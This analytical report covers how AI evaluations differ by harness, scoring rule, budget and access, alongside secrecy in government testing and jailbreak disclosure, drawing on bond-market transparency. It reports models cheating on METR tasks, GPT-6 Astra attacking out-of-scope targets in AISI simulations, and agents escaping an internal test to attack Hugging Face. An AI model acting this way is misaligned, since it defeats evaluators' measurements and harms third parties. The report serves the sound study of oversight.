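Bessembinder and colleagues suggest that trading costs fell 20% among bonds outside TRACE because investors used the published prices to judge similar bonds. Trading may also have been getting cheaper everywhere. In that case, costs would have dropped from 100 to 80 without TRACE, and TRACE would have cut them from 80 to 50, a reduction of 38% rather than 50%. Goldstein and colleagues avoid most of this uncertainty because they had a comparison group from the start. They attribute the lower costs to investors being able to negotiate better once they could see what others had paid.

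These studies measured what investors paid to trade. They don't show that bond prices became better at predicting which companies would default.

Transparency can also hurt dealers. A dealer who buys a large block of bonds usually needs to resell it, and will get lower bids if others know this. When trades are public, the dealer may therefore offer less for the block or refuse it. Goldstein and colleagues found no sign of this in medium-grade bonds. But Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, found that trading fell by 41.3% in the last group of bonds whose trades were made public, most of which were risky. Price variation within a day for the same bond also fell by 24.7%, so the investors who still traded were treated more consistently.

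*Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008) describes another drawback of TRACE. Dealers and their customers complained that dealers had become reluctant to hold bonds and no longer shared their research. Some of the dealers' business moved to other products, such as credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. If AI developers reacted similarly to compulsory publication, the public would see more results, but evaluators might lose access to staff and internal models. The evidence from TRACE therefore supports publishing basic facts about what has happened more strongly than it supports publishing everything insiders know.

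### How a consolidated tape works

A consolidated tape can combine trades from dozens of venues only if they all use a common format that covers at least the security, price, quantity and time. Without a shared code for each security, a computer could not match trades in the same share across venues.

The venues' clocks also have to agree. Suppose a price falls on one exchange and, 50 milliseconds later, on another. If the second exchange's clock is 100 milliseconds slow, the combined record will show the price falling there first, and researchers will draw the wrong conclusion about where the news arrived. US rules require brokers to keep their computer clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, whose Australian data came from a single source, mention inconsistent time stamps as a problem for research on US dark trading.

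The United States has had a consolidated tape for shares since the 1970s. Exchanges must send their trades and best displayed prices to central processors, and brokers generally have ten seconds to report trades made elsewhere, including those in dark pools. The processors sell the combined data and share the revenue. According to Markets Media's *What is the value of market fragmentation*, half of that revenue is divided based on completed trades, including those in dark pools. Dark pools therefore benefit from contributing, but the article criticizes the payments for encouraging further fragmentation.

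The EU first tried to get a tape without requiring venues to supply it with data on fixed terms. Its rules allowed companies to set up tapes from 2018, but for years nobody did. A 2024 revision made it compulsory to contribute data and provided for a single operator for each type of asset. In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) chose Ediphy to run the bond tape and EuroCTP, a company backed by European exchanges, to run the tape for shares and exchange-traded funds. These tapes are too new for anyone to know how they will affect prices, but the failed first attempt is consistent with Madhavan's argument that separate venues may stay separate unless the law intervenes.

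Both systems withhold some details of large trades to protect dealers. TRACE publishes trades above $5 million in safer bonds as "$5 million+", so rivals can't see exactly how much a dealer has to sell. The 2024 EU rules allow the price and size of the largest bond trades to stay secret for up to four weeks, which usually gives the dealer time to sell.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Several authors have applied ideas from finance to AI. Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly of the AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council, argued in Tech Policy Press that securities filings turn a company's private knowledge into facts that auditors, banks and journalists can use. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that insurers, auditors, customers and investors use standardised information about AI to reward companies that reduce risks.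 Both proposals concern what companies tell the people they do business with. No published work appears to compare confidential AI testing with dark pools, so the analogy remains untested.

The Australian distinction between block trades and dark trades applies fairly well to AI testing. If a developer lets METR examine an internal model that it would never have shown to the public, the confidential test adds knowledge, as a block trade adds a buyer. If a university team that used to publish its tests signs a confidentiality agreement instead, the public loses information, as it does when ordinary trades move into a dark pool. The 10% threshold doesn't apply, because outsiders don't know how many confidential AI tests there are and so can't calculate what share of all testing is hidden.

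The results for small companies may also have a parallel in AI testing. The public can probably do without one confidential result about a popular model that dozens of people test, but a confidential result about a little-known model may be the only one there is.

TRACE helped investors without revealing which dealer had made a trade or why. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system could similarly use a short record of other people's tests to question the developer's claims, even if it never saw the full reports. Markets also offer some support for restricting who may see details. *Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes* (Brugler and Comerton-Forde, 2025) found that less information about orders leaked from dark pools that kept out high-frequency traders, whose computers can act on such information in a fraction of a second. Less leakage helps the investors inside the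 pool, but it doesn't show that the public is better informed.

### Where it fails

Markets combine information through price discovery, without anyone having to collect it. By contrast, if an evaluator finds a flaw in an AI model and tells only the developer, outsiders see no change. Markets also correct some price differences automatically. If a share costs $10 on one exchange and sells for $10.10 on another, traders can profit by buying on the first and selling on the second until the prices meet. There is no similar profit in reconciling two conflicting safety scores.

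Some trading venues add little information of their own. Periodic auctions, for example, collect orders and match them at intervals. ESMA found that 99.9% of orders in Europe's periodic auctions took their prices from elsewhere (reported in Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Similarly, a website that repeats developers' own safety scores adds little new information about AI risks.

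Insurance might give AI risk something like a price. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return, *E(X)*, minus a penalty for uncertainty, *λσ(X)*, where *σ(X)* is the standard deviation of the return and *λ* measures how much the buyer dislikes risk. If a company expects to gain $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $4 million and a *λ* of 0.5, the system is worth $8 million to it. If reliable tests reduced the standard deviation to $2 million, the value would rise to $9 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $1 million for those tests.

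Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation normally leaves out harm to other people, which much safety testing is meant to prevent. Insurers also struggle to assess systems whose workings they can't see, and a failure in one widely used model could lead to claims from many customers at once.

Stock markets and AI testing also differ in who controls access. A listed company can't choose who researches it or trades its shares, but an AI developer decides who may test a model before release and can refuse a critic. *How Dark Trading Harms Financial Markets*, by Halim, Riyanto and colleagues, reports a market experiment in which dark trading made prices less accurate when only a few participants had information about an asset's value, but not when the information was widely spread. Unreleased AI models are closer to the first case. The comparison with listed companies improves after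 release, when many more people can test a model, although with less access than the developer has.

The information itself can also be dangerous, as with the nonsense string. A fixed delay works for a bond dealer, who only needs time to sell. But the string stays dangerous until all five companies have repaired their models, which might take two days or a year. A four-week delay would be too long if the repairs took two days and far too short if they took a year.

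A tape can combine trades easily because one share in a company is the same as another, and its price is in dollars wherever it trades. AI test results have no common unit. Nobody can add a score on DualChem's chemistry questions to the number of hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take over Zero Energy. Even the results of two hacking tests may not be comparable if the harnesses differ.

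## How the same AI system scores in different tests

Some AI models have gone through several tests, or the same test under different conditions. Comparing the results shows how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the tester's choices.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

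The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when a game gets long. The two runs also used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize published the scores for every setting:

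| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap varies too much to convert a score from one harness to the other by adding a fixed amount. The measured effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to max more than triples the score on the Standard harness but adds only 0.6 points on the Provider Adapter.

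OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised long games. The official harness discarded the reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the finding.

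ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model in the same way, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Many news reports made a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this too. Astra's lead was 92 points in that comparison but 55 points when both models were tested on the Standard harness.

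### What counts as a success

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need for it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

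| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails the other two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded on 20% of the tasks, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the tester discards the six tasks, the model succeeded on two of the remaining four, so its horizon is about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeded on 80%, so its horizon is longer than 20 hours.

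Counting cheats as failures probably underestimates Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

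All three scoring rules also depend on detecting cheating. AISI has reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. If METR and AISI tested the same model under the same scoring rule and one of them caught more cheating, their results would differ.

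### Two models under one name

In spring 2026, AISI tested two checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI reported that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The second finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

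Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to attribute this difference to the new version with confidence. If the nine successes were divided at random between two groups of ten runs, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. If the same success rates had come from 100 runs each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Other results make a real improvement more plausible. The second checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking and security benchmarks into one index. It found the early version very close in ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the later one about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months).

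Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so people argued about the model without realising they meant different versions. Sceptics said GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking. Epoch AI thinks they were right about the early version, but Anthropic had given the stronger version to its partners. Some of the benchmarks were also too easy for both companies' models to show much difference between them.

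Scores can differ even when reports name the system precisely. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

Testers usually stop a model after a certain number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter hacking tasks and up to 100 million for simulated networks. With the 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

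AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. But the limit probably makes progress look slower than it is, because AISI finds that newer models benefit more from large budgets. For example, if the horizon grew from one hour to four in a year, it doubled every six months. If the limit reduced the older model's result by 20%, to 0.8 hours, and the newer one's by half, to 2 hours, the doubling time would appear to be about nine months. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the doubling time would still be six months.

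Testers can also give a model a larger budget by allowing more attempts. AISI usually reports the average success rate of single attempts. In its system cards, OpenAI counts a task in its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, as Epoch AI notes. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>).

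Readers can't work out from a model's overall single-attempt score how it would do with several attempts per task. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten tasks on any attempt, while another always solves one task and never solves the other nine. Both average 10% with one attempt per task. If a task counts as solved when any of 16 attempts succeeds, the first model would average about 81% and the second would still score 10%.

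### Tests with safeguards switched off

In September 2026, AISI reported how often OpenAI's models attacked targets outside their instructions during simulated security work. In these software supply chain attacks, the models tampered with software that other people would install. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2% (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

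AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block this kind of activity. In its account of another AISI test, OpenAI explained that the institute disables them to measure a model's underlying capability. OpenAI protects the released product by training its models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers while people use them, and looking for abuse afterwards.

The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the released product would do this. If the model behaved the same way and the safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, the rate in the same simulation would be 2.9%, or 0.3% if they stopped 99%. Finding the real figure would require rerunning the simulation with the safeguards on.

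Other test conditions could also have affected the rate:

- Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. A human user might have said no. The older models never asked.
- AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted targets clearer. Astra then attacked targets on the simulated internet only occasionally, but it did not stop entirely.
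- The model may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of this.

The result still matters for the released product because it suggests that OpenAI relies partly on filters outside the model to prevent these attacks. Customers therefore have reason to ask how well those filters work.

OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. It said that Sol ran without production safeguards, but did not say in the comparison whether Astra did too.

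The two tests used different tasks and counted different things, so no adjustment can reconcile their results. A model could respect the limits in OpenAI's scenarios and still break those in AISI's. Someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would conclude that Astra is safer than Sol in this respect, while someone who read only AISI's findings would conclude the opposite. Together, the results support the narrower claim that Astra's behaviour depends on the situation and that a score of zero in one test doesn't rule out failures in another.

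### Public and private questions

Scale keeps DualChem's questions secret because a model may learn public ones in training, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will get that 30% right, plus 40% of the rest, for a score of 58%. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

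Outsiders can find faults in a benchmark if they can read its questions. Epoch AI examined CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software weaknesses, and found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so it treated 95% as the highest possible score. Epoch AI also used results from security company XBOW's private benchmark, but it could not confirm any details beyond what XBOW had published, so outsiders can't tell how good that benchmark is.

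Truong and colleagues propose a hybrid that would keep a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answers, private but publish its design, which covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its questions are secret, but its publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

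| Benchmark | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | Public | Public |
| SEAL (Scale AI) | Private | Mostly private, apart from broad categories |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test (US government) | Private | Partly public |
| Proposed hybrid | Private | Public |

The hybrid also discourages developers from training for the test. Developers who know that coding makes up 90% of a score may concentrate on coding. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which the examiner announces two possible sets of weights but not which one will apply, so the examinee has to prepare for both. This works best when the examinee dislikes risk and knows their own strengths better than the examiner does.

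However, testers usually have to send their private questions to the computers of the company whose model they are testing. The company could record each question in full and use it in training.

Publishing the design also wouldn't have exposed CyberGym's vague descriptions, because finding them required reading the tasks. A hybrid benchmark therefore needs at least one outside reviewer who can see the questions and is free to report faults. Truong and colleagues mention outside audits as one way to make private tests accountable.

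### What separate teams find

Requiring everyone to use the same test would make results easier to compare, but every result would share that test's faults. Suppose a developer's staff and an outside team each miss 30% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of the flaws get past both teams, but if they have exactly the same blind spots, the second team finds nothing new.

Outside teams find problems that developers miss. In 2025 the American government institute, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for its users, and found two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent. CAISI at first thought they were useless to attackers, but after further work it produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK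 AISI* (2025). OpenAI wanted to show the value of the partnership, but it had little reason to invent a vulnerability in its own product.

That success depended on having time for a second look. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders with better access would miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and would also raise fewer false alarms because they could rerun and debug tests. They note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

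Different tests can also show the limits of a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect record on Zero Energy, so that test can't show how much better a future model is at the same goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. Astra did much better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A reader who saw only the Zero Energy result might overestimate Astra.

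In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks. The two teams used different tasks, so a fault in one set is unlikely to explain the similar trends. However, both trends rely on estimates of how long people need for a task, and AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks.

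Governments have also run tests together. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed leading closed American models in hacking ability. An international exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats to improve test methods, according to AISI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since worked on shared practices, including at a meeting in Seoul. AISI's posts about the network in February and July 2026 both have "open questions" in their titles, which suggests the members have not settled on a common method.

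A joint verdict is easy to read but can hide disagreements between the teams. Readers would learn more if each team tested the same two models twice, once with a shared harness and once with its own. Differences between the teams' results under the shared harness would point to random variation or to how the teams ran and scored the test. Any further differences when the teams used their own harnesses would point to those harnesses. Using two models would also show whether a harness favours one of them, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest it can.

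### The facts needed for a comparison

Even when two reports use the same tasks, readers need six facts from each before they can attribute a difference in scores to the models. If either report omits one of these facts, the omitted fact could explain the difference instead.

| Fact | Can readers correct for a difference afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Model version | No. Someone has to test the same version again. |
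| Safeguards | Only if a tester ran the same model with and without them. |
| Harness | Only if a tester ran the same model in both harnesses. |
| Budget | From a larger budget to a smaller one, if the tester recorded progress during the run. |
| Number of attempts | Yes, if the tester published how often the model solved each task. |
| Scoring rule | Yes, if the tester published each outcome or enough detail to score the runs again. |

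The model version is the hardest factor to deal with later, because a developer may withdraw it. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after an update replaces it.

Differences in token budgets can be easier to adjust for. AISI publishes graphs of how many steps each model had completed at each level of token use. Readers can look up how far a model had got after 10 million tokens of a 100-million-token run, but if the tester stopped the run at 10 million, they can't work out how far the model would have got with 100 million.

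Differences in how scores are reported can often be resolved with arithmetic. XBOW reported its results as odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate, and Epoch AI converted them back. Odds of 3, for example, mean a success rate of 75%. But Epoch AI could not use Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower, because its index uses the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published. When OpenAI changed the set-up of one of its hacking tests, Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as separate benchmarks rather than guess at a conversion.

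Reports should also say which runs they left out. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 100% to 92% and create a difference between the models that doesn't reflect their ability.

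AISI also disclosed that a set-up error gave both models more access to the simulated network than it intended. Both had the same advantage, so readers can still compare them with each other. But AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. If a future model does worse from outside, readers won't be able to tell from the old scores whether it is less capable or had a harder start.

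## What testers may see and publish

Readers can compare two tests only if the testers knew the relevant facts and were free to publish them. The evidence on this comes from documents and testimony. Contracts and executive orders show what people are allowed to do, though not what they usually do. First-hand accounts show how the rules work in practice, but often come from people with a stake in changing them. Indexes score many companies by the same criteria, mostly using what the companies have disclosed.

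### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things that a developer can give an outside tester: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them part of how the model arrives at an answer, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and may also let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and change all of the model's internal calculations.

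Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once. A tester with black-box access who makes the request 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it comply. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities might notice the risk after one request.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
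|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including to versions without safety training and with filters switched off | Grey-box access, including fine-tuning | White-box access |
| Information | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), sensitive topics in the training data, details of the safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | Also the product's technical settings and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
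| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires developers who sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues read the first level as the code's minimum but acknowledge that other readings are possible.

In practice, testers often get less time than this. Access before release has ranged from none to 20 working days, apparently the most any developer has given. Outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, for example. No outside tester appears to have had white-box access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues relied on public reports, so they may have missed access that companies did not disclose.

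More outsiders may soon need access. Six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### What "no problem found" means

A clean result is more reassuring when the test was more likely to find a problem if there was one. Suppose 20% of new models have some dangerous ability, and two testers use tests that never raise a false alarm. One test detects the ability 90% of the time and the other 30%. After a clean result, either tester could truthfully report finding no problem, but the chance that the model has the ability would fall from 20% to about 2% with the first test and only to about 15% with the second.

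Each limit on access can make a test less likely to find a problem:

- **No access before release.** Testers can only use the product on sale. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and caps on the number of requests may leave them with too few results to draw conclusions. If they do find something, customers already have the model.
- **Black-box access only.** Testers can't try every possible request, so the result depends on how good they are at guessing which ones will cause trouble. They may easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They also can't use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.
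- **Little information.** If a model fails to answer a question about nerve agents, testers who haven't seen the system prompt may not know whether it lacked the knowledge or was following an instruction.
- **Little time.** With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious weaknesses.

A longer test isn't always better, because developers may keep changing the model while outsiders test it. A finding of no problems may then apply to a version that no customer uses. Extra time can't fully make up for limited access, since a tester with black-box access could still miss a backdoor after two months.

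Developers can sometimes provide reassurance without sharing documents. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This made it less likely that METR had missed something OpenAI knew about, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Charnock and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not measure how many problems testers miss at each level. Much of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models, which anyone can download. The direction of these effects is therefore clearer than their size.

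### The White House testing framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Agencies share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order provides for nondisclosure terms and doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

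Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. If partners receive a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September, two months before the public release. News reports, including one by CBS News, have described this period simply as 30 days before release.

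The American executive order's maximum of 30 days, or about 21 working days, is close to the EU code's minimum for most tests. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or the date testing would begin (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Officials had shown the framework to a select group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

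Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". The public knows about that review because OpenAI chose to mention it, but doesn't know what the government tested or found. If a developer says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its model passed, did badly or was never reviewed.

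Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies for it on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, citing exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal or privileged communications. One of the records was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework still appeared to be unpublished in early December.

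### The argument over secrecy

Critics of the secrecy include groups that usually disagree about regulation. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the point of a government test is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If nobody knows the criteria or the evaluators, the result could reflect political favour or a grudge.

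The Center for Democracy and Technology and more than two dozen other groups made a similar case in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They added that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. For instance, a start-up can't prepare for a test without seeing its criteria.

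A Semafor column gives two reasons not to be alarmed. The first is that the science of AI safety is so immature that the government has little of substance to hide. The second is that the framework's real use is to let officials learn early what new models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence, information they would want to keep private anyway.

The two sides partly agree. Londoño and the coalition accept that some details should stay secret, while the column admits that a secret process doesn't inspire confidence. They still disagree mainly about whether to publish the criteria and the names of participants. Security is a weak reason to hide the names, because an attacker gains little from learning that the NSA has reviewed a model. It is a somewhat better reason to hide exact thresholds, since a developer might tune a model to stay just below them.

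People could cite the immaturity of the science to argue for or against publication. Officials may not want to publish rules that they expect to change within months. But new tests often contain mistakes, and outsiders can't find those mistakes without seeing how the tests work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners.

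Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic says officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

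Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had to infer the connection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, confirmed that the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed to tell one another about ways to bypass safeguards. Anthropic does not say in either post whether Amazon had warned it before the government acted.

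Anthropic considered the finding minor. It said that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The company also reported that researchers at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had reasons for the order that they didn't share with Anthropic. But if Anthropic's account is right, the company was best placed to check and repair the flaw, yet had to work out which report the government was worried about.

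The case also shows how easily people could misread a clean result. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Narrower jailbreaks could still exist, and Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find some.

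Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and to tell it about significant jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) interpreted the pledges as an attempt to deal with security concerns in advance and avoid further delays. Keeping them would better inform officials but would not, by itself, inform the public.

### How researchers report jailbreaks

Independent researchers have no special access to unreleased models, and when they find a jailbreak in a released one, they may struggle to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

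Barton-Cooper and Gleave are both affected by the rules they describe. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and has disagreed with them about how serious its findings were. Their quotations from the developers' rules are therefore stronger evidence than their explanations of the developers' motives.

Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but the form doesn't let them explain how they got it. Google has said disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

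OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity grade based on criteria they can't see. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Anthropic forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, even after they have been fixed.

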